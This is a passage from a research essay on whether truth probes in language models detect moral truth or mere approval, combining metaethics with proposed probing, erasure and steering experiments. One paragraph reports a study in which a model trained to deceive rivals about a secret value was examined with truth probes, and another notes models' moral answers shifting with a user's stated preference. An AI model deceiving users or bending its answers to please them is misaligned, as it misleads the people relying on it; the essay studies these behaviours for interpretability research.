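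Strength of disapproval can't easily explain the consistent differences between foundations. Loyalty and authority almost merged in all 14 models, and the pair also had the highest cosine similarity in Reblitz-Richardson's smallest model at layer 7. Neither study recovered the division the theory predicts between foundations that protect individuals and those that bind groups, though Reblitz-Richardson's test for it was too weak to detect a small effect.

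### Reversing the moral direction

Cho and colleagues tested more directly how much a model's moral judgments depend on one direction. They built a difference-in-means direction from 48 good and 48 bad acts, then reversed the activations along it while Qwen2.5-7B rated moral scenarios. Doing this in the middle layers lowered the correlation between the model's ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. If the ratings had depended on that signal alone, the correlation should have turned negative. Each intervention changed only one layer, so later layers may have recomputed part of the judgment from the rest of the sentence. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a model that stores a verdict in one place and then reads it off.

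A model can represent each kind of wrong separately and still produce transfer between facts and morals through approval alone. If each kind of wrong also had its own direction in the two-direction model, at right angles to both truth and approval, a difference-in-means probe trained on simple factual statements would give these directions no weight, because they do not vary in such statements. The probe would still sort approved from disapproved claims as well as it does without them.

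## If moral judgment is a kind of approval, is approval still a confound?

Treating approval as a confound assumes that judging an act wrong is different from disapproving of it. Many philosophers deny this. If they are right, a probe that detects disapproval in "Stealing from the poor is wrong" has found the moral judgment itself, and a researcher who removes disapproval from the data removes what they meant to study. How far this objection applies depends on what moral judgments are and on whether the probe picks up approval from the moral claims or from the factual ones.

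### Judging as disapproving

Ayer (1936) gave a blunt version of the view in *Language, Truth and Logic*. According to Ayer, someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states nothing more than "You stole that money". The word "wrongly" only expresses disapproval, as a horrified tone of voice would. On his view, "Stealing money is wrong" makes no factual claim, so it is neither true nor false, and two people who differ over it have different feelings but don't contradict each other. Philosophers call later views of this kind expressivism.

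Ayer distinguished expressing a feeling from reporting one. People can show boredom by their tone and gestures without saying "I am bored". Similarly, on Ayer's view, someone who says "Tolerance is a virtue" expresses approval without claiming to have it, so the reply "You don't approve of it" does not contradict the statement.

Stevenson (1937), in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms*, argued that people mostly use moral words to influence each other. A munitions maker who calls war good is trying to change public opinion, not describe it. If he learned that few people approve of war, he might insist more strongly that it is good, because there would be more minds to change. Allan Gibbard, a later expressivist, described the state of mind behind a moral judgment as accepting a system of norms, and later as something like having a plan.

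On any of these accounts, a model whose moral judgments resembled ours should have an approval signal in its activations for moral claims. But Ayer's version also undermines the argument from overlap to belief. If people do not hold moral judgments as facts, a clean truth probe should not be able to sort a model's moral claims, and we should be suspicious when a factual probe does. Most current expressivists are less strict, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*. Many accept that moral judgments express beliefs in a secondary way. Others accept that moral claims can be true in a thin sense, in which true sentences share no substantial property. Both groups could expect a factual probe to transfer to moral claims to some extent.

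### Consensus as the truth condition

Relativists hold that moral claims can be true, but only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), "Polygamy is morally wrong" may be true relative to one society and false relative to another. In *Anthropology and the Abnormal* (1934), Ruth Benedict called morality "a convenient term for socially approved habits".

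If this is right, the labels in ETHICS are more than a proxy for moral truth. When raters who speak for their society call an act wrong, their verdict is close to what makes it true that the act is wrong. A probe that detects their approval then detects moral truth relative to that society. Better data from the same society could never distinguish that approval from that truth, because they are the same by definition.

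Some relativists instead think the truth of a moral claim depends on the individual speaker. For the philosopher Jesse Prinz, "Action X is right" is true when the person who says it approves of X. The relevant attitude would then be the model's own, if it has one, rather than the raters' approval.

Most relativists confine their relativism to morality. They do not think that widespread belief makes the Great Wall visible from the Moon. A probe that followed consensus would therefore still be wrong about factual claims like this one.

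### The contamination is on the factual side

Moral realists, by contrast, hold that "slavery is wrong" is true or false regardless of what the speaker feels or the community accepts, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* explains. For them, approval is at most evidence of moral truth, and poor evidence when a whole community is mistaken. They would therefore call approval a confound in moral data, as in factual data.

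The two-direction model shows why these disagreements about the moral claims matter less than they might seem to. In it, a factual probe that had picked up approval sorted moral claims almost perfectly, although those claims varied only along the approval direction a. An expressivist can say that a is the model's moral judgment, a relativist that it marks what makes the claims true, and a realist that it marks evidence for them. On all three views, the probe's score is the same, and none of it comes from the truth direction t.

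All sides in this debate accept that the truth of a factual claim, such as that water boils at 100°C, does not depend on approval. Approval is therefore a confound in the factual training data even if moral judgment is a kind of approval. The probe picked it up only because it happened to accompany truth in that data, so the overlap does not show that the model represents moral judgments the way it represents facts.

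A researcher can therefore test the inference without settling what morality is. In the two-direction model, balancing approval against truth in the factual statements reduces the probe to chance on those moral claims, provided the two directions are at right angles. If a balanced probe still sorted real moral claims, the language model would be representing them along the same direction as facts. A realist or a relativist could welcome that result, but Ayer would probably attribute it to grammar, since "Stealing is wrong" has the same grammatical form as "Grass is green".

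Gibbard's work suggests a harder case. He treats warrant as the basic normative idea, so calling an act admirable means that admiring it is warranted, and calling a claim credible means that believing it is warranted. A model could have a single signal for "warranted" that covers both. That signal would be part of factual judgment itself, whatever the training data, and balancing approval against truth might not remove it. The overlap would not make moral judgments beliefs, because admiring and believing are different responses. The compliance test by von Klinski and colleagues gives a reason to take the possibility of a shared signal seriously, since their plain truth probe behaved much like a probe for what a reply *ought* to be.

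### Three things called approval

The word "approval" can refer to at least three things inside a model. The model may have its own attitude toward an act, meaning whatever inclines it to recommend the act or advise against it, with or without feeling. It may represent that other people approve. Or it may assent to a sentence, meaning it accepts what the sentence says.

Ayer already distinguished the first two. "X is wrong" can express a moral judgment, or it can state that a particular society finds X repugnant, which is an ordinary sociological claim that can be true or false. The table assumes a chat model with conventional present-day views.

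| Sentence | Model's own attitude to slavery | Approval by others that the sentence reports | Does the model assent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slavery is wrong." | Against | None | Yes |
| "Most free citizens of ancient Athens approved of slavery." | Against | Yes | Yes |
| "Slavery was right in ancient Athens." | Against | None, unless "right" means "approved there" | No, unless "right" means "approved there" |
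| "Athens is in Greece." | Does not arise | None | Yes |

Assent is the only kind of approval that groups the first sentence with the last, so it is the kind that would make an overlap between facts and morals interesting. We would not expect a probe that tracked the model's attitude to slavery to separate the first sentence from the third. A probe that tracked reported approval would pick out the second.

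Sturgeon and colleagues' results on historical figures suggest that, outside role-play, a truth direction does not follow what other people believe. But the claims in those experiments were mostly factual, and believing a claim is different from approving of an act.

Assent alone would not satisfy an expressivist either. Accepting "Athens is in Greece" might consist in a belief and accepting "Slavery is wrong" in a disapproving attitude, even though the model marks both sentences as accepted. Herrmann and Levinstein require that a model use a representation, so how the model uses the assent direction also matters. Stevenson held that anyone who recognises something as good must thereby acquire a stronger tendency to favour it. If the direction affected what the model recommends when a claim is moral, but only what it infers when a claim is factual, it would have a different function in each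 case.

### Widely approved but wrong

G. E. Moore (1903) argued in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*, that "good" cannot be defined in other terms. Suppose "good" means "what we desire to desire". We can still meaningfully ask whether it is good to desire to desire something. If the definition were correct, we would be asking only whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it, which is not what we have in mind. Moore likewise thought that asking whether something is good is a different state of mind from asking whether people approve of it.

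The argument supplies claims of the form "People approve of this, but it is wrong", which make perfect sense. For example:

- "Everyone in this town approves of beating servants, but it is wrong."
- "Everyone in this town approves of beating servants, and it is right."

A probe that tracks reported approval should give a higher score to the second sentence, whose verdict matches the town's. A probe that tracks truth, as a realist understands it, should score the first higher, and so should one that tracks the model's own attitude. The pair can therefore identify a probe that only tracks reported approval, but it cannot distinguish one that tracks truth from one that tracks the model's own disapproval.

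Expressivists accept this, because they agree with Moore's point about other people's approval. On their reading, the first sentence reports the town's approval and expresses the speaker's disapproval. Ayer rejected defining "right" as "generally approved" because one can say without contradiction that some generally approved actions are not right. Stevenson objected that the definition would let people prove a moral claim by taking a vote. Changing it to what most people *would* approve if they knew all the facts would still let a vote settle the claim once they knew those facts.

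A relativist has more trouble with the first sentence. The relativist can easily accept it if the town is foreign and the speaker's own standards apply. If the town is the speaker's whole society, the sentence seems false, and critics have long complained that relativism leaves a society unable to criticise itself. The relativist can answer that a society's practices sometimes violate its deeper convictions. Otherwise, relativism makes the distinctive prediction that the score should depend on whose society does the approving.

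Moore's argument shows that the two questions are different, but it doesn't show that they ever have different answers. He allowed that whatever we desire to desire might always be good. A model could likewise represent moral truth and approval separately and still give them the same value for every claim in a dataset. A probe's high score on ordinary moral claims would then be equally good evidence that it tracks either one.

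### Stating a moral claim without endorsing it

Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, used this piece of reasoning against the idea that calling an act bad is simply condemning it:

1. If doing a thing is bad, getting your little brother to do it is bad.
2. Tormenting the cat is bad.
3. So getting your little brother to torment the cat is bad.

The argument is valid only if "bad" means the same throughout. But when a parent says the first line, they are not yet condemning anything. Geach concluded that a moral sentence, like a factual one, has a content that stays the same whether someone asserts it or only supposes it with "if".

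To see what this predicts for a probe, take a moral claim that the model does not accept:

- "Reading novels is wrong."
- "If reading novels is wrong, then so is writing them."

Only the first sentence condemns novel-reading, so a probe that tracked the condemnation expressed in the text should react only to that sentence. A probe that tracked the model's own attitude to novels should score both sentences the same. A probe for assent should score the first low and the second high, because someone who loves novels can reject the first and still accept the conditional. The comparison is less clear with "Lying is wrong", because the model presumably disapproves of lying whether or not the sentence begins with "if".

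Geach's point also suggests comparing moral claims with factual ones. By the end of the clause "If reading novels is wrong", a model's activations can already reflect the "if". If the model treats both kinds of claim alike, the "if" should change its activations for this clause in much the same way as for "If Paris is in Germany".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* sets out several expressivist replies. Simon Blackburn proposed in 1984 that "If lying is wrong, telling your little brother to lie is wrong" expresses an attitude to other attitudes. The speaker approves of letting disapproval of lying lead to disapproval of getting a brother to lie. Someone who accepts the conditional and disapproves of lying, but not of getting a brother to lie, has attitudes that clash. Critics answer that a clash of attitudes is not a logical contradiction. Expressivists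 can point out that commands also seem to have a logic, even though a command is not a belief. For example, "If it is raining, take an umbrella" and "It is raining" together call for taking an umbrella.

Hybrid theories give moral words a descriptive meaning as well as an expressive one, and the words keep their descriptive meaning inside an "if" clause. Some form of expressivism is therefore compatible with almost any result from the novel sentences, but the experiment would still show which signal the probe was using.

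Negation causes them a related problem. Someone called Fred may:

- not believe that murdering is wrong,
- believe that *not* murdering is wrong, or
- believe that murdering is not wrong.

Disapproval can explain only two of the three ways to negate "Fred thinks murdering is wrong." If Fred doesn't think murdering is wrong, he doesn't disapprove of murdering, and if he thinks not murdering is wrong, he disapproves of not murdering. Thinking that murdering is not wrong seems to need another attitude, something like toleration. The philosopher James Dreier has suggested that expressivists need to distinguish indifference to an act from indecision about it.

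This distinction applies to Ying and colleagues' probes whenever the assistant replies "This is not wrong." A model could accept that reply because it represents the act as permissible or merely because it registers no disapproval. The examples cannot separate these possibilities, because filtering ETHICS had removed most of the cases that leave people undecided.

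## What experiment would separate truth from approval in moral claims?

The experiment needs factual claims in which truth and approval vary independently, so that a probe can learn one without the other. It also needs moral claims in which approval of the act, the pleasantness of the wording and acceptance of the claim vary independently. With both sets, researchers could choose between three hypotheses about a language model:

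- Shared truth signal: the direction that separates true facts from false ones also separates the moral claims that the model accepts from those it rejects.
- Shared approval signal: moral claims vary only along an approval direction, and factual probes sort them because approval usually accompanies truth in the factual training data.
- Both signals: moral claims vary along both directions.

### Factual claims in which truth and approval conflict

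*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows why the factual set matters. In its experiment, a system prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, so we can't tell from those conversations which of the two a probe has learned. In a Gemma model that had learned through rewards to deceive rivals, a truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000, but they also had about twice as many training examples. A fair comparison between ordinary facts and the crossed set below should therefore use equal numbers of examples from each.

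| | Welcome | Unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| True | "Smallpox no longer infects anyone." "Most children now live to adulthood." | "Some doctors make fatal mistakes." "Most amateur singers will never be famous." |
| False | "No doctor ever makes a fatal mistake." "Most amateur singers will become famous." | "Smallpox still infects millions of people." "Most children now die before adulthood." |

Each false sentence denies a true one, which reverses both whether the sentence is true and how welcome it is. If all the true sentences were good news, truth and approval would match perfectly. Using equal amounts of good and bad news, each with its denials, removes the correlation.

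Welcome news is only a rough proxy for social approval. People dislike hearing that smallpox still infects millions, but they would not condemn someone for saying it. A model may represent sad claims and offensive ones differently, so some of the unwelcome sentences should be insults or tactless truths.

Testing a model on popular misconceptions would separate truth from common assertion. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), a study of populations of language models, lists fifteen, including that bats are blind and that Vikings wore horned helmets in battle. Researchers could pair each misconception with its correction and keep only the pairs that the model judges correctly when asked neutrally.

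### Moral claims with three separate factors

In the moral set, each act appears with two verdicts, one that most people endorse and one that they reject.

| Act | Wording of the act | Do people approve of the act? | Endorsed verdict | Rejected verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bringing flowers to a sick friend is ..." | Pleasant | Yes | "acceptable" | "wrong" |
| "Sawing off a rotting leg to save a patient is ..." | Unpleasant | Yes | "acceptable" | "wrong" |
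| "Charming a lonely widow into giving away her savings is ..." | Mostly pleasant | No | "wrong" | "acceptable" |
| "Stealing from the poor is ..." | Unpleasant | No | "wrong" | "acceptable" |

A probe that tracked only the pleasantness of the words, approval of the act or the presence of the word "wrong" would have an AUROC of 0.5 at separating endorsed claims from rejected ones. Using the same scores to separate approved acts from disapproved ones, or pleasant wording from unpleasant, would show how much the probe responds to approval and to pleasantness.

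Four further kinds of sentence would test narrower explanations:

- Contested claims, such as "Eating meat is wrong." A probe that tracked consensus should score them between the endorsed and the rejected claims, roughly in line with the share of people who agree.
- Past norms, such as "A wife must obey her husband." Sorting moral claims by present and past approval, much as Sturgeon and colleagues sorted factual claims by truth and past belief, would show whether a probe follows current opinion or the older texts in the training data.
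- Reports of opinion, such as "Many people once thought that duelling was honourable." This is true whatever one thinks of duelling, so a truth probe should score it high.
- Embedded claims, such as "It is false that kicking dogs is acceptable." The sentence contains a claim that people reject, but as a whole it is one they endorse.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The table gives the AUROCs that the two-direction model predicts when truth and approval match in 90% of ordinary facts. For the second column, researchers would erase approval and valence from the activations and then retrain the truth probe. They would train the approval probe to separate welcome from unwelcome sentences in the crossed factual set.

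| Hypothesis | Truth probe from ordinary facts, tested on moral claims | The same after erasing approval and valence | Approval probe, tested on moral claims | Steering that changes moral verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared truth signal | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Along truth |
| Shared approval signal | 0.96 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Along approval |
| Both signals | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Along either |

The first column is nearly the same under all three hypotheses, so good transfer from ordinary facts fits any of them. Erasure shows whether approval alone accounts for the transfer. If it doesn't, the approval probe distinguishes a shared truth signal from a combination of truth and approval. Real AUROCs will be less extreme, and transfer that falls only partly after erasure would need closer analysis.

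If the truth and approval directions were at right angles in the model, training the truth probe on the crossed set would have the same effect as erasing approval. If they overlap, balanced data still leave some approval in the probe, and erasure removes it along with part of the truth signal. At a cosine similarity of 0.3, erasure would shorten the truth signal by about 5%.

For the steering test, the experimenter would ask the model whether it agrees with "Stealing from the poor is wrong" and, separately, with "Stealing from the poor is acceptable." Steering towards truth should raise agreement with both claims. Steering towards approval of the act should raise agreement with the second and lower it with the first. Asking whether the model rejects each claim would show whether the direction merely makes the model say "yes" more often.

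If steering with a truth direction has no effect on moral answers, the direction may be too weak. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) checks for this by steering a model only while it answers a question with two possible one-word answers, then measuring how far the log-probabilities of the answers move. Most of the paper's vectors shifted the choice as intended, but some failed. A truth direction should pass a similar test on factual questions before anyone interprets its failure on moral ones, especially as steering with Ying and colleagues' general truth direction made factual answers slightly worse.

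### How erasure can mislead

The usual erasure method, *LEACE* (2023), makes the average activations of two classes equal while changing the activations as little as possible. In the two-direction model, approved statements are mostly true when truth and approval match in a share p of cases. The difference between the averages for approved and disapproved statements is then twice

(2p − 1)t + a

Erasing approval removes this whole mixture, including some truth. The only linear score left, apart from noise, is

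T − (2p − 1)A

This score is uncorrelated with approval across the whole dataset, but it still contains an approval component with the opposite sign. The table shows how a new truth probe would behave after this erasure, with the noise still at 0.5.

| Share of facts where truth and approval match | Truth probe on facts after erasure, AUROC | The same probe on moral claims that carry only approval, AUROC |
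|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0.50 | No signal left to train on |

At 90% agreement, the probe ranks nearly every disapproved claim above every approved one. If the moral claims carried truth and approval equally, their AUROC would fall from 1.00 to 0.67, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the probe had mostly tracked approval. At 100%, as with the ETHICS labels, erasing approval also erases truth.

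The problem goes beyond this simple model. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that when two labels are associated, an eraser that hides one across the whole dataset must either destroy the linear signal for the other or leave the hidden label readable among examples that share the other label. In their chest X-ray example, chest tubes are strongly associated with collapsed lungs. After standard erasure, a test on the whole dataset seemed to show that the embeddings contained no more information about the tube than the diagnosis did. But a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

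The proposed solution is to estimate the unwanted differences separately within each class. In the two-direction model, this means comparing approved with disapproved statements among the true ones, and again among the false ones. Truth does not vary within either group, so the comparison isolates the approval direction, a. After a is erased, the truth probe has an AUROC of 1.00 on facts and 0.50 on moral claims that carry only approval, even when truth and approval match in 90% of examples. The method needs examples of all four combinations of truth and approval, so it cannot help when the two always match.

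Switching to another standard eraser would not help either. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) designed an eraser that removes one concept while preserving the covariance between the activations and another label. But they also proved that all linear erasers that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions once a new probe is trained without regularisation.

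Researchers should fit the eraser only on the factual set. Fitting it to the endorsement labels of the moral claims would remove whatever separates endorsed claims from rejected ones, including any truth signal, so transfer would fail no matter which hypothesis is true.

The experiment should also check what else the eraser removes. *MANCE* (2026) tests erasers on the properties most and least correlated with the erased one. Here, the closely related properties might include politeness and popularity, and the unrelated ones tense and sentence length. If tense becomes unreadable, the eraser has damaged the activations generally, and we can infer little about approval from a fall in moral transfer. Linear erasure can also leave information that a small neural network could still read, so the transfer test should include such a network.

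### Further controls

People should rate every sentence for familiarity, valence and approval, so that researchers can test whether truth still predicts the probe's score after controlling for these ratings. A separate group should give each type of rating. Cho and colleagues did this for morality and grammar, with 67 English speakers in each survey and an average of 41 ratings per sentence, so that a person's view of an act could not affect their rating of the sentence's grammar.

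A study should also report how well each confound alone predicts the truth labels, using the formula from He and colleagues. For example, if 90% of true statements and 10% of false ones have the confounding property, that property alone gives an AUROC of ½ + (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.9. On the crossed set, approval alone should give an AUROC close to 0.5. If a probe's AUROC is no higher than a confound's, the study has not shown that the probe tracks anything more than that confound.

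The activations should come from the full stop of bare statements, where a later request for a verdict cannot influence them. Factual and moral statements should also have the same format. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe on plain text and tested it on a chat format in Llama 3.3 70B. The probe ranked true statements above false ones at layer 56, with an AUROC of 0.92, but was at chance at layers 24 to 30. A probe's failure on moral claims could therefore come from a difference in format.

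Comparing a base model with its post-trained version would show whether training on human ratings strengthens the link between truth and approval, but the result depends on whether researchers train a new probe for each version. Jayabahu gave one model fourteen different system prompts. Probes trained separately for each prompt had AUROCs between 0.08 and 1.00 on conversations with rivals, while a single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.00. But a fixed probe may be less reliable when the weights change, because the truth direction can rotate. Sturgeon and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.58 between the directions before and after training on harmful advice. Reporting results for both fixed and retrained probes would show how much of any difference between the models comes from retraining the probe.

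Different kinds of probe should also give similar results. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared logistic regression, a support vector machine, difference in means and a small neural network on true and false statements. Logistic regression and the support vector machine did best and the network did worse, so a more flexible probe is not always better. If difference in means transfers to moral claims much better than a variance-corrected probe does, approval in the training data is a likely reason.

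### The closest existing experiment

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, ran part of the moral half of this design on 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a few words, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Other pairs involved prudence, manners, design or reasoning, and one of these compares greeting the host of a party with avoiding the host. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227 after removing unclear ones. They then added "is" or "is morally" to each phrase and measured how much more probability the models gave to continuations such as "good" than to ones such as "bad".

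They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the better version of a phrase into the worse one, to see which heads changed the verdict. In each model, the ten heads they had earlier identified as moral accounted for about the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on pairs for other norms. The ratio was 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it. Adding a single direction to the activations also shifted moral, non-moral and purely descriptive judgments alike.

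These results suggest that models use much the same internal mechanisms for moral disapproval as for disapproval of bad manners or a badly trimmed hedge. That supports a general approval signal, which the second hypothesis needs, but Liga and colleagues did not test whether the signal also affects judgments of factual truth. They have released their pairs, so a researcher could add verdicts and score the resulting claims with a truth probe. If the probe sorted etiquette claims and moral claims equally well, the overlap with facts would not be specific to morality.

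The study also shows how a single word can distort a moral probe. Liga and colleagues looked for features that distinguished moral from neutral prompts. These features are directions in the activations that a separate model had learned to pick out. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, their average activation on neutral prompts rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when the prompt ended in "morally". On moral prompts, it fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when "typically" replaced "morally". The moral set should therefore include versions without any explicitly moral word.

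Separate studies have covered the other parts of the design. Ying and colleagues ran the transfer, erasure and steering tests, but their moral labels matched approval. von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on facts that conflict with instructions, but tested it only on factual claims. Cho and colleagues varied moral value independently of grammar and price, but did not use a truth probe. None of these studies trained a truth probe on facts that conflict with approval and then tested it on moral claims.

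### Who decides which moral claims are true?

Unlike the crossed factual set, the moral set has no answer key. There are three main ways to get the labels needed to compute an AUROC.

The simplest way to label moral claims as true or false is by consensus, as ETHICS does. An experiment with these labels can show that a model represents widely endorsed moral claims in the same way as true facts, especially if transfer between factual and moral claims persists after approval is erased. It cannot show whether the probe would follow moral truth where the majority is wrong. Factual probes also have this limitation to some degree. Bao and colleagues say that theirs probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective truth. Claims on which past and present majorities disagree would help identify whose consensus the probe follows, but not which majority was right.

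A second option is to use the model's own stable answers as the target, as von Klinski and colleagues did for facts. This is the right choice if the question is whether a model holds its moral views as it holds facts. But the answers could themselves come from training on approval, so a probe that matches them could still be tracking approval.

Models' moral answers also shift with context. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, asked 22 models about moral dilemmas in three question formats and two answer orders, ten times each. Adding a vivid description of suffering, an explicit benefit or a family tie usually made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the action that breaks a moral rule. Some of that change is reasonable, since people also respond to such details and a family tie may be morally relevant. Shifts caused by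 irrelevant cues are harder to justify. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* reports that short cues, such as a user's stated preference, moved choices by 12 to 18 points on average across three tests. The labels should therefore come only from claims on which the model gives the same answer under cues in both directions. This filter would probably remove many of the contested cases, where the model's view and the consensus are most likely to differ.

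The remaining option is to stipulate a moral theory and calculate the labels from it. If an act counts as right whenever it saves the most lives, then killing one healthy patient to give organs to five others is right, although almost everyone would condemn it. In such cases the labels differ from approval. If a probe trained on balanced facts gave a high score to the claim that this killing is right, that would be surprising evidence that the model's truth signal follows the theory. A low score would be ambiguous, because the probe could be following approval or the theory could be false. The dilemmas that Sauter and Schirmer used allow a similar test with a different theory, since each offers a choice between an action that breaks one of ten common moral rules and one that does not.

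Logic settles the truth value of a few moral sentences, whichever moral theory is correct. "If kicking any animal is wrong, kicking a dog is wrong" is true on every moral theory, and "Kicking dogs is wrong and kicking dogs is not wrong" is false on every theory that respects logic. Researchers can use such sentences to test whether a truth probe works on moral vocabulary at all, but the results won't show whether the model represents a plain verdict such as "Kicking dogs is wrong" as true.

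For plain verdicts, the most useful claims are those on which the three kinds of label disagree. If raters endorse a claim that the model consistently rejects, a low probe score means the probe is not following the raters, though it may still be following the model's own disapproval. Only the factual set, where truth is labeled separately, can show whether the probe's direction represents anything besides approval.
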